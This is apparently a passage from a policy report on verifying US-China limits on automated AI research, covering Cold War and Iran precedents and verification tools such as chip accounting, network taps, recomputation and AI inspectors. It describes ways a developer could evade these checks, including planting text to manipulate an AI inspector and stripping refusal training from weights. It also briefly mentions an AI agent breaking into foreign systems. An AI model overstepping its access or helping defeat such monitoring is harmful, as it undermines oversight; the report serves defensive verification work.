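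But a rival that had imagined a two-year lead would be relieved to learn that the lead was eight months. A developer that doesn't know what its rival believes cannot predict the reaction. The developer could show visitors how people supervise the agents and hide its best model, but the visitors might then suspect that the hidden model was doing the research.

States can find it just as awkward to reveal weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because they would expose how far its stocks had fallen, a shortage the navy's political head called the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections might then have led France to doubt Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. A Chinese laboratory might similarly hide how few chips it had, and American analysts might mistake its secrecy for a hidden programme.

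### Declarations about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not set up a body of inspectors. According to Harack and colleagues, this was because the great powers thought that secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously, and because thorough inspections would have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. Inspections like these would expose AI companies' trade secrets too. But governments probably would not accept the same uncertainty about secret violations if they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage from AI.

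Since 1987, members have instead exchanged annual declarations, and they expanded the forms in 1991. The declarations cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, and any weapons programme since 1946. Nobody checks them, and in most years fewer than half of the members have submitted one.

The Soviet Union took part in the Biological Weapons Convention's information exchanges while secretly running a huge biological weapons programme. Western governments learned the details mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected to Britain in late 1989. Russia admitted the violation in 1992. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the visits that followed, judged in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the exchanges' form on past programmes required too little information to show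 how large a programme had been or whether it had ended.

The forms were modestly useful. Once Russia had made a declaration, Britain and the United States could press it to explain the gaps, and in September 1992 Russia promised to clarify the declaration.

Governments have also tried to add checks to the convention. In 1992 a group of government experts known as VEREX began looking for scientific and technical ways to verify compliance, and diplomats later spent six years negotiating a protocol. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) think rapid progress remains unlikely, and that an effective regime would need declarations, visits and inspections similar to those for chemical weapons.

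### Visits to each other's laboratories

Pasechnik's account led President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher to confront Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit. The United States, Britain and Russia formalized the arrangement in September 1992 in a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had stopped its offensive research and agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time.

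| Date | Event | What the visitors found |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | British and American experts visit four Soviet institutes | Chambers for testing germ aerosols, signs of smallpox research, and locked doors |
| December 1991 | A Soviet team visits four American sites | Derelict equipment from the weapons programme that the United States ended in 1969 |
| November 1992 | British and American observers attend a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute | Worrying work still under way, although the Russian inquiry finds nothing wrong |
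| October 1993 and January 1994 | British and American experts visit four Russian sites | Evidence at three of them of suspicious activity since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings |
| February and March 1994 | Russian teams visit three American sites and one British one | Remains of a factory from the 1940s, and no current weapons work |

Officials at the Soviet institutes said that the milling machines were for grinding salt, that the explosive test chambers were for agriculture, and that quarantine rules kept visitors out of the plague laboratories. At one site, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials denied it. Kelly writes that the long negotiations before the first visits had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

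Later rules limited visits to two days. The hosts defined each site by its legal boundaries, so visitors could not follow a suspicious process into the building next door without giving up a visit elsewhere. Russia also refused access to its military laboratories, which were central to the programme. In 1994 Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their past weapons work, but Russia's eventual account was far from complete. The last formal communication was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer.

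The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they reached, and Kelly thinks they encouraged President Boris Yeltsin's 1992 admission. Some laboratories dismantled equipment or changed their work, although Russia's economic collapse may have contributed as much to this as the visits did. The visits never established whether the programme had ended. Kelly considered it remotely possible that it had, but believed that distrust would continue either way because Russia had not cooperated fully.

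Russia was hiding something, so ordinary cheating explains its behaviour at least as well as the transparency-security trade-off does. The trade-off is easier to see in the American case. Pfizer had no weapons to hide, but it feared for its commercial secrets and admitted the Russians only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company, but the industry's anger contributed to the United States rejecting the 2001 protocol. A British company, Evans Medical, handled its Russian visit comfortably with help from government advisers. American AI companies would probably react more like Pfizer, since they worry even more about theft.

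Two lessons from the visits apply to AI. The visitors depended on defectors to tell them where to look and which answers to doubt. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, who had helped host the early visits, confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors. The other lesson is that when a host closes off part of a site, visitors judge that part by how much they believe of what they were told about the rest. An AI company could have an innocent reason to hide a training method, but a Chinese inspector who already distrusted the company would assume the worst.

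### Iran's banned research

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers banned some weapons research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally checks nuclear material, and the Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes that Iran's standing agreement with the agency aims to verify that such material does not go into weapons. But simulating a bomb on a computer requires no uranium, so Section T of the deal banned such simulations, along with several kinds of equipment for setting off and studying a nuclear explosion. Iran could use some of the equipment for other purposes, but only with permission from a joint commission of the deal's members. The ban had no end date.

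In September 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" because Section T, unlike other parts of the deal, did not require Iran to make declarations or guarantee inspectors access. Russia argued that the agency had no authority over Section T. The section's text never mentions the agency, as Iran News Daily's *IAEA Has No Authority over JCPOA's Section T* explains.

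Jarrett Blanc disputed this reading in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017). He pointed out that other parts of the deal and a Security Council resolution gave the agency the task of verifying all of Iran's nuclear commitments. According to Blanc, the agency reported that August that it was doing so, and it reportedly believed that its existing powers covered 90 to 95% of the job.

Inspectors reportedly wanted two more tools. One was a baseline declaration of Iran's past work and equipment. Blanc expected this to be incomplete and misleading, and considered intelligence more reliable. The other was a list of technical specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc thought this would be worse than having no list, since Iran could then work openly with equipment just below the limits. His objection also applies to AI. If an agreement capped the number of chips running agent-designed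 experiments at 50,000, a developer could run 49,000 without breaking it.

Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017) notes that the banned activities had no accepted use without the commission's permission, so inspectors who found any sign of them would not have to prove what Iran intended. AI negotiators would struggle to copy this strength, because a ban on AI agents that write training code would cover much of the software industry. A narrower rule might work better, such as a ban on launching a frontier training run that no person had approved, because no ordinary business needs to do that.

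Nobody had produced public evidence that Iran was breaking Section T. Some American critics argued from its record, and Senator Tom Cotton said that if Iran had no covert programme, it would be the first time in a generation. Brookings warned against treating inference as evidence. The inference had some basis, since Iran had concealed weapons research before. Questions about that research took years to resolve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran and the agency agreed in 2007 on a plan to settle outstanding questions, and Amano issued his final assessment in 2015.

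The United States left the deal in 2018, mostly for other reasons, and the dispute over Section T was never settled. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several scientists, claiming that Iran was secretly working on a weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Iran had by then enriched uranium close to weapons grade, so hidden research was not Israel's only concern. But the attack shows that a state may use force partly because it fears research that nobody can check to everyone's satisfaction.

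### A nuclear test has a size

One late Cold War experiment went much better. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States spent much of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding it. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried these waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked larger there.

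Seismic magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in explosive power. If the Kazakh rock added 0.35 to the magnitude and nobody corrected for it, the estimated power would be too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal 150-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 440 kilotons.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans favoured measuring with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing showed how powerful the explosion was. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurements, and the experiment let scientists compare the two methods. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty finally came into force that December.

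The hosts knew in advance what the visitors would learn. Both sides wanted the same measurement and ran the same risk, and the 1990 rules let the host use devices that kept the cable from picking up clues to the weapon's design. The Iranian and Russian inspectors had a much less well-defined task, because they were looking for evidence of a purpose.

The success was also limited, because the treaty did not restrict what scientists could learn from a test, and both countries went on developing warheads with explosions below 150 kilotons. Under a similar agreement on AI, states could count the chips assigned to agent-designed experiments without learning what the agents had discovered. But a nuclear explosion produces seismic waves that other states can detect without the tester's cooperation, while the size of an AI experiment appears only in the operator's own systems.

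### What AI research leaves behind

An AI laboratory keeps far better records than a germ laboratory. Its systems can store the agents' commands, every change to the code, the jobs that ran on each chip, and copies of models saved during training. To hide their work, Soviet biologists had to clean buildings and invent uses for machinery. A developer could delete its files in minutes, but the gap might look suspicious. To forge records convincingly, it would have to make the code history, chip logs, power use and staff messages agree. AI agents might make such forgery easier.

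The IAEA already relies on this kind of comparison. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the IAEA checks each country's reports against the agency's inspections and other sources, such as news and trade data. She examines 24 of its tools and looks for AI equivalents. She considers a public database of open information about AI highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as much less feasible, since it would need an international body with power over companies. The inventory would also show only which machines a developer had, so inspectors would still need records of what those machines did.

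Chips are easier to account for than germs, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of a country's computing power inspectors can account for in permitted uses, the less remains for forbidden ones. But the records that show which uses are permitted also contain the developer's secrets, so the trade-off remains unless a device can confirm a fact about the records without showing them to the inspector.

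Automation may also remove the source that mattered most in the Russian case, which was insiders. Pasechnik knew what his institute did because he ran it, and hundreds of his colleagues could have revealed parts of the same work. If agents did nearly all of a laboratory's research, only a few people might know enough to expose it, although any one of them could take out a much fuller record.

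## Could inspectors or devices verify how a developer uses its own models?

Engineers have designed devices that could confirm a fact about a developer's records without revealing the records, and two companies began testing some of these devices in 2026. The devices are best at checking what a set of chips computed. A rival worried about automated AI research also wants to know what the result was for, which is especially hard to check for internal use because nobody outside the company takes part.

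If a developer declares that 60,000 of its chips served customers last month, inspectors could ask a sample of those customers. A bank, for example, has its own invoices and copies of the answers it received, so the developer would need the bank's help to fake its orders. When one of the developer's engineers gives a job to one of its agents, no one outside the company has a record of it. Inspectors can only compare the company's records with each other, with physical measurements and with what the staff tell them.

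A developer might say that a cluster only runs a finished model for ordinary purposes. To convince a rival, it would have to show that it has declared all its large clusters, that this cluster's chips run only inference, that they run the model it named, and that nobody uses the output for AI research.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, similarly separates checks on declared chips from the search for undeclared ones. It describes six ways of checking. Three use hardware (security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use), and three use people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies). Each gives evidence independently, so a cheat would have to defeat all six at once. But the paper considers only rules for thousands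 of chips running for months, so a method that reliably catches a giant training run may miss the small experiments that make up most AI research.

### Are all the large clusters declared?

Under chip accounting, each state reports how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras so that no one can remove chips unseen. Other inspectors watch the chip factories to record every new chip. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start these visits immediately, because they need only permission to enter, not new technology.

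Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten newsletter article about the group's proposals. If that is right, investigators could not trace about 300,000 of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips. Those chips would have many owners in many countries, but a government that collected a third of them could fill about the largest hidden site that open-source analysts think possible. The 98.5% is a best guess, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

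The location of future chips could be checked remotely. Servers in several known places would send a chip a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several measurements narrow down the region. This could show that a chip had left the country, with no need for a foreign inspector to enter the building. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart see the key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could use it to make another machine reply in the chip's place.

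The accounts also depend on which chips they include. Harack and colleagues point out that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to run but would leave much AI work outside it. In its *Summary*, a plain-language update of Scher and Thiergart's report, MIRI judges most ordinary processors and non-data-centre graphics chips too weak to need monitoring for now. That seems right for frontier training, but small research experiments would fit on exempt chips much more easily.

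Some sites would be hard to inspect even if the developer's own government agreed. IFP notes that American and Chinese developers both use large numbers of chips in third countries, whose governments would also have to admit the inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres built into containers, for militaries that refuse to reveal where their chips are. Inspectors could examine the containers and fit them with monitors before the military moved them to a secret location. The rival would then know how many chips the military had without learning where to attack them.

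If a state leaves a cluster out of its accounts, inspectors never visit it, and intelligence agencies have to find it. Harack and colleagues accept this, as does IFP. Chip accounting still helps, because it limits how many chips such a site could hold.

### Do the declared chips run only inference?

During training, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls. Inference usually draws less power, and its power use is steadier because requests arrive at different times. IFP suggests that simple power meters, like those in homes, could record these patterns without revealing anything else.

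Early evidence suggests that training and inference are easy to tell apart if the operator isn't trying to disguise its work. Nobody knows whether the method would still work if the operator made training look like inference or tampered with the meters, though IFP expects disguise to be costly. Scher and Thiergart doubt that meter readings would be enough against a well-resourced state. They think the method would improve if inspectors could first see some of the developer's code to learn what each kind of job looks like on its hardware.

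Another approach is to make training impractically slow. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that run a model to answer questions mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need to check the wiring but not the code.

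*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, published in August 2026 by the start-up Lucid Computing, gives a detailed design. It divides chips into groups of 72, and a device limits each group's traffic to 125 megabytes a second in each direction. A group answering text requests at full speed needs about 6 megabytes a second, and one handling many images might need 60, so honest customers should not notice the limit. A router also sends each request to a randomly chosen group, which makes it hard for groups to pass work to one another.

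Lucid considers a developer trying to train a model with 60 trillion weights, which it takes to be ten times the size of today's. Ordinary training exchanges adjustments to the weights after every batch. At the capped speed, sending one adjustment per weight, at one byte each, would take more than five days. Even allowing for known ways to communicate less, Lucid estimates that the limits would multiply the cost of the run by at least 350. An AI model produced the analysis behind that estimate, and nobody had yet built the design or tried to defeat it. Lucid expected to have a working version for testing within months.

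Lucid acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the current frontier. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about automated research. The cap would not stop a small experiment, which fits inside one group of 72 chips and barely uses the network. It also would not stop the agents' reasoning or much of reinforcement learning, because both are inference.

Lucid also requires that each group of chips only answer requests, which may be more useful here. Software elsewhere has to carry out any web search or program an agent requests. If inspectors could confirm that the group did nothing else, the agents' experiments would have to run on a separate cluster that the developer had declared for the purpose. Inspectors could count the chips in that cluster without reading any code, which would give them an upper limit on the number of chips running agent-designed experiments.

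It is hard to confirm that chips do nothing else, partly because a half-trained model could sit in memory between other jobs. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes one remedy, which the firm has started to test. Inspectors send the machine a short starting number, from which it must calculate enough further numbers to fill its memory. They then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow too little time to recalculate them. If the machine answers correctly in time, it must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

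In July 2026, Amodo estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 servers in this way would take about 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them, because disks write slowly. It extrapolated both figures from tests on smaller equipment, after correcting an error in an earlier version. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* (2026) argues that developers could probably work around existing prototypes, but stricter measures, such as a wipe every few minutes, could probably delay them by at least a year if governments acted early. A wipe that takes 43 minutes is too slow to repeat that often.

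### Is it the declared model?

A rival will also want to know that the model a developer uses internally is the one the developer described. Amodo Design and Lucid are both working on ways to prove such claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a developer proving that it uses a specific model that passed certain tests for its own AI research.

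The main method uses hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing anything in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A check would go as follows:

1. The developer gives the inspectors a hash of the model's weights and of the software that runs it.
2. Network taps, which are small devices on the cables into and out of the cluster, compute hashes of all the traffic as it passes. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the traffic itself stays with the developer.
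3. The inspectors later choose some of the recorded jobs at random.
4. The developer sends the original data for those jobs to a secure facility. It cannot alter the data first, because the altered version would no longer match the hash.
5. Computers at the facility run the declared model on each request again and compare the new answer with the recorded one. The inspectors learn only whether the two match.

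Random checks of this kind, known as recomputation, can be powerful even if they cover few jobs. Suppose that 1% of the recorded jobs break the rules because a different model ran them. Each job the inspectors pick has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that 300 picks are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Recomputing 300 jobs therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This is true whether the cluster ran a hundred thousand jobs or ten billion. The table shows how the result changes with the share of jobs that break the rules.

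| Share of jobs that break the rules | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost certain | About 30 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

A developer that broke the rules in only 0.1% of its jobs would pass 300 checks undetected about three times out of four. But if inspectors ran 300 checks every day, its chance of going undetected for ten days would be about 5%. IFP compares the method to tax audits, which deter cheating even though auditors don't read every receipt.

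Inspectors should sample by computing time instead of by job. A secret training run might appear in the log as one job among a million, so checking 300 random jobs would almost certainly miss it. If the run used 1% of the cluster's computing time, checking 300 random moments on random chips would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

Some mismatches would have innocent causes. Lucid notes that AI chips do not always give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation. If 0.5% of honest jobs failed to match, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Naci Cankaya of MIRI warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but that a cheat could pass off real violations as faults if inspectors treated every fault as innocent. He wants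 the parties to find out in testing which errors are common, and to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that must end by identifying either a technical error or deliberate cheating.

The developer and the inspectors must both trust the computers that do the checking. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard together. Neither side could read its contents. Cankaya doubts that two hostile governments could trust the same advanced chips. In his design, each side makes the simple devices it relies on, several machines repeat each calculation, and physical barriers control what information leaves the facility.

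Security features inside the chips could replace some of this equipment. Some leading AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden while the chip works and produces a signed statement about the code it is running. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could quickly start using this on an important portion of the world's AI chips. Adding new security features would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design the chips and then sell enough of them to matter.

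A rival would also have to trust the manufacturer. Inspectors cannot check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing could not easily rule out that an American company had built a hidden weakness into its chips. Washington would have the same worry about Huawei. Cankaya thinks governments are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist pressure from their home governments.

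A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model or the data and without anyone having to trust a chip. IFP says that such proofs currently need far too much extra computing for everyday use, and suggests prizes for faster methods. Earlier prize competitions for other uses of these proofs produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times.

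Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. Far more data moves between the chips inside the building, so tapping those connections would be harder and would probably have to start with part of a site. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues focus on the outside connections, aiming to stop a developer from secretly getting the results of an unrecorded job out of the building. Their method doesn't determine whether the recorded jobs are allowed, and it doesn't cover undeclared clusters.

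### Is the output used for AI research?

If inspectors recompute 300 internal jobs and every one matches, they have good evidence that the developer's log is accurate, but they still don't know how the developer used the results. Suppose an agent in one of those jobs made a data-loading program faster. Recomputing the job confirms which model did the work, what the engineer asked for and what code came back, but the job would match whether she then used the code for a fraud detector or for the next frontier model. Recomputing every job in the log would not help, because what people do with a result afterwards is not part of the computation.

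Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. He thinks a full record of requests and answers would in principle let inspectors check for violations of any rule. This is plausible for fraud or help with biological weapons, where the text usually reveals the purpose, but much less plausible for AI research, where the same request might come from a bank or a frontier laboratory. IFP says, for example, that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only if its aim was to make AI safer "may be impossible to verify in principle".

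An AI inspector could read records that no foreign official would be allowed to see. IFP describes a trusted AI system that would examine the sensitive data, give the shortest useful answer, such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped. Even yes-or-no answers reveal something, and twenty of them are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions. A developer could also plant text in its records to manipulate the inspector, and IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and the defences against them.

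The inspector would also misclassify some jobs by accident. Suppose it flags 90% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones. If a developer ran 3,000 jobs and all were permitted, the inspector would flag about 150. If 2% were forbidden, it would flag about 200. Nearly three-quarters of those 200 would be false alarms, so nobody could accuse the developer over any particular job, but an honest developer would almost never get that many flags by chance. The facility could therefore report only whether the total had passed an agreed limit. To set the limit, the parties would need to know the inspector's error rate on that developer's work. A developer that planned to cheat would have a reason to make its permitted work look suspicious while they measured that rate, because a higher rate would raise the limit.

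Inspectors could also look at where the output of a developer's agents ends up. Amodo lists training a model with agreed code and data among the claims that a developer might prove. If a developer had to submit a hash of the training code for every frontier run, the secure facility could later compare that code with the agents' recorded output and estimate how much of it they had written. This would come closer to measuring the feedback that makes intelligence recursion possible. However, it would miss ideas that came from the agents, because an engineer could read in an agent's report that a method worked and write the code herself. Inspectors would also get the estimate only when the next frontier run was about to start.

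The developer's staff may know the purpose of work even when the records don't show it. An interviewer can ask engineers who chose last month's experiments, whether anyone rejected an agent's proposals, and what the largest cluster was used for. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. They envision staff reporting a narrow set of violations confidentially, without having to make their employer's secrets public.

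The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about a violation. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. If only ten people know, which might be enough in a heavily automated laboratory, the chance is about 10%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is unlikely if a government threatens them or if they all believe that the project protects their country. Loyal staff can also rehearse their answers to interviewers. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

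Researchers disagree about how far an agreement could rely on evidence from staff. Baker and colleagues think a fully developed programme of this kind might verify compliance on its own, although they call its effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues consider such evidence too unreliable for an agreement to depend on and would use it alongside technical checks. That is sensible for facts that devices can also check, such as which model is running. But devices cannot establish the purpose of research, so an agreement that restricted research by purpose would have to rely partly on what people said.

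Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train the AI agents themselves to refuse work that would violate an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. MIRI cautions that no existing defence stops a determined attacker who has a model's weights from removing such restrictions, and a developer always has the weights. Like the inspectors, the agent would also usually have no way to check an engineer's claim that the faster code was for a bank.

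### What could inspectors check now, and what would take longer?

The table gives a rough judgement for each claim. The middle columns assume that governments cooperate.

| What the developer claims | What inspectors could check now | What they might check after a few years of serious work | What may never be certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has declared all its large clusters | The number of chips at declared sites | New chips, from the factory onwards | That nobody has hidden older chips in small sites |
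| The chips run only inference | Power use, if the operator isn't disguising it | Network limits and recorded jobs across whole data centres | That no small experiment has taken place |
| They run the declared model | A small test cluster | Random samples of the jobs in a large data centre | That no very rare substitution has occurred |
| Nobody uses the output for AI research | What staff say when asked | How much of the next model's training code the agents wrote | The purpose of a particular job |

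Estimates of how long the technical work would take are fairly optimistic. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that inspectors could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might need only several months of focused work to design, build and install devices outside the chips. Scher and Thiergart expected that one type of secure monitoring processor could be ready in under two years, but that most other methods needed years of research. The AI Futures Project estimates that the technology for monitoring declared data centres is one to two years away, according to Astral Codex Ten.

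These estimates assume a level of effort that had not been reached by late 2026. Even by some optimistic measures, IFP counted barely 50 people worldwide working on technical verification. *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a network tap, summarises a progress report by Amodo on 17 pieces of engineering that its approach requires. Amodo was actively working on four, and most of the others had not started or were not on track.

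The two pilots are also very small compared with the sites they are meant to prepare for. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This is a sound way to test a security device, but methods that work on a few racks may be slow or unreliable at the scale of a frontier data centre.

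IFP wants industry, government and charities to fund larger trials, starting with test clusters and moving on to a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify. An ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP also suggests a competition in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected, but admits that no competition could match the efforts of a real intelligence service. Cankaya adds that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise attacks on it in secret, though it would still have to beat every layer of the real system each time.

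The American government would help lead IFP's proposed programme. IFP acknowledges that this could make other governments trust the results less, but thinks speed probably matters more than international support at this stage. That is reasonable if the aim is to have working devices soon. But to reassure the Chinese government, Chinese engineers would need the chance to take the devices apart and try to defeat them, and waiting to involve them would delay that testing.

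## Which agreements have been proposed, and what have governments accepted?

By the end of 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about accidents. Researchers, companies and their employees had proposed much stronger measures, up to an international halt to progress towards superintelligence. A stronger agreement would calm more of a rival's fears, but it would need more inspection, and a state could usually gain more by abandoning it.

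States can often leave an agreement legally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Notice periods like these work for weapons that take years to build, but an AI developer can move its chips to research in a day. A rival would therefore care more about breakout time, which is how long a state would need to get what the agreement forbids once it stopped complying. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of at least a year.

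The table orders seven possible agreements from weakest to strongest. The limit on the model gap and the cap on research chips extend IFP's proposal, which asks companies to publish these figures but sets no limits.

| Agreement | What it would reassure a rival about | What someone would have to check | How a party could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | A break-in by an AI agent was an accident | The agent's records | Stop calling, or stop answering |
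| Notice of a research milestone | No leap has happened in secret | That silence means nothing has happened | Stay silent |
| Shared risk guidelines | The other side takes the dangers seriously | Whether its companies follow the guidelines | Ignore or rewrite them |
| Limit on the gap between internal and released models | The other side has no far stronger model in reserve | When each internal model finished training | Keep the next model back |
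| Cap on chips used for AI-run research | Automated research can only go so fast | How many chips each site has and what they do | Move chips from customers to research |
| Ban on research without human direction | No intelligence recursion has begun | Who chooses and approves the experiments | Tell the agents to carry on alone |
| Halt on the path to superintelligence | Nobody is close to dominance or to losing control | Nearly all AI chips, and the work of leading researchers | Start training again |

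### Telling the other side

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. An AI version would cover agents that break into foreign systems, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how China or the United States would convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack.

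A phone call blaming a runaway agent would not be enough, because a government caught spying could make the same claim falsely. The caller would probably also have to hand over the agent's records, including its developer's instructions. Those records would reveal some of the developer's methods, but far fewer than a tour of its laboratory would.

A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel that technical staff used every week would be more likely to work in a crisis than one reserved for emergencies. But even a working channel might not reveal that a laboratory had begun an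 intelligence recursion, since that could happen without any accident to report.

An agreement to notify rivals when a laboratory reaches a research milestone would address automated research directly. The closest precedent is a 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Each side could detect the other's launches by satellite, so it would have noticed a missing or false notification. Outsiders cannot see when a laboratory reaches a new level of automation, so the milestone would have to be something that leaves records, such as the first frontier training run planned by AI agents.

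Anthropic gave public notice of this kind in November 2026, when it told American financial regulators that it had met its threshold for doubled progress. Officials in Beijing could read the notice at the same time as investors. Notice after the fact might reveal a lead that a rival could no longer close, and advance notice would show a frightened rival how long it had left to act. Notice would therefore be safer if it came with a promise about what the developer would do next.

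Shared guidelines would supply part of that promise. IFP wants the two governments to use their dialogue to develop guidelines for managing the risks of automated research. These could set thresholds for unacceptable risk, describe how much human oversight the research needs, and recommend how companies should divide their resources between making models stronger and making them safer. IFP does not ask either government to commit to the guidelines. It thinks they would mainly be useful for making officials and companies plan for the "day after" an explosive rise in capabilities.

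At a summit in Seoul in 2024, American and Chinese companies signed the same document. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two signatories could stop at very different levels of risk.

Guidelines would mainly show a rival that the other side was competent. A Chinese official who feared that an American laboratory would lose control of its agents might be relieved to learn that American officials shared the worry. Guidelines would do little to reassure an official who feared American dominance, because a state can be careful with its AI systems and still seek dominance.

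### Limiting the research

An agreement might require developers to release a model within three months of finishing its training or stop using it internally. Developers could file a hash of each finished model with a neutral body to prove its date. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to release or stop using the earliest of the three unreleased models that METR examined by October 2026.

Washington would have a strong reason to refuse. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and IFP cites an American industry estimate that preventing it could add about seven months to the American lead. Every early release would give Chinese developers a new model to learn from, though accepting that loss would also make the American promise more credible. The limit could also push developers to release dangerous models to the public.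 They could avoid this by releasing models only to selected customers, but then the rival could not test them.

A cap on chips would limit research more directly. According to IFP, the leading companies now use more of their computing power to develop their next models than to serve customers, so a low cap would force them to make major changes.

Suppose a developer has a million chips and the agreement lets it use 100,000 for AI-run research, including the agents' own reasoning. The developer complies for a year, then leaves and gives its agents 500,000 chips. If agents do all the research and their numbers grow with the chips, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would become five times as fast. If the extra chips only run experiments, the pace would roughly double. Either change could happen within days, so the breakout time would be very short. Network limits like Lucid's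 would lengthen the breakout time for large experiments, because the developer would have to rewire its data centres while inspectors watched.

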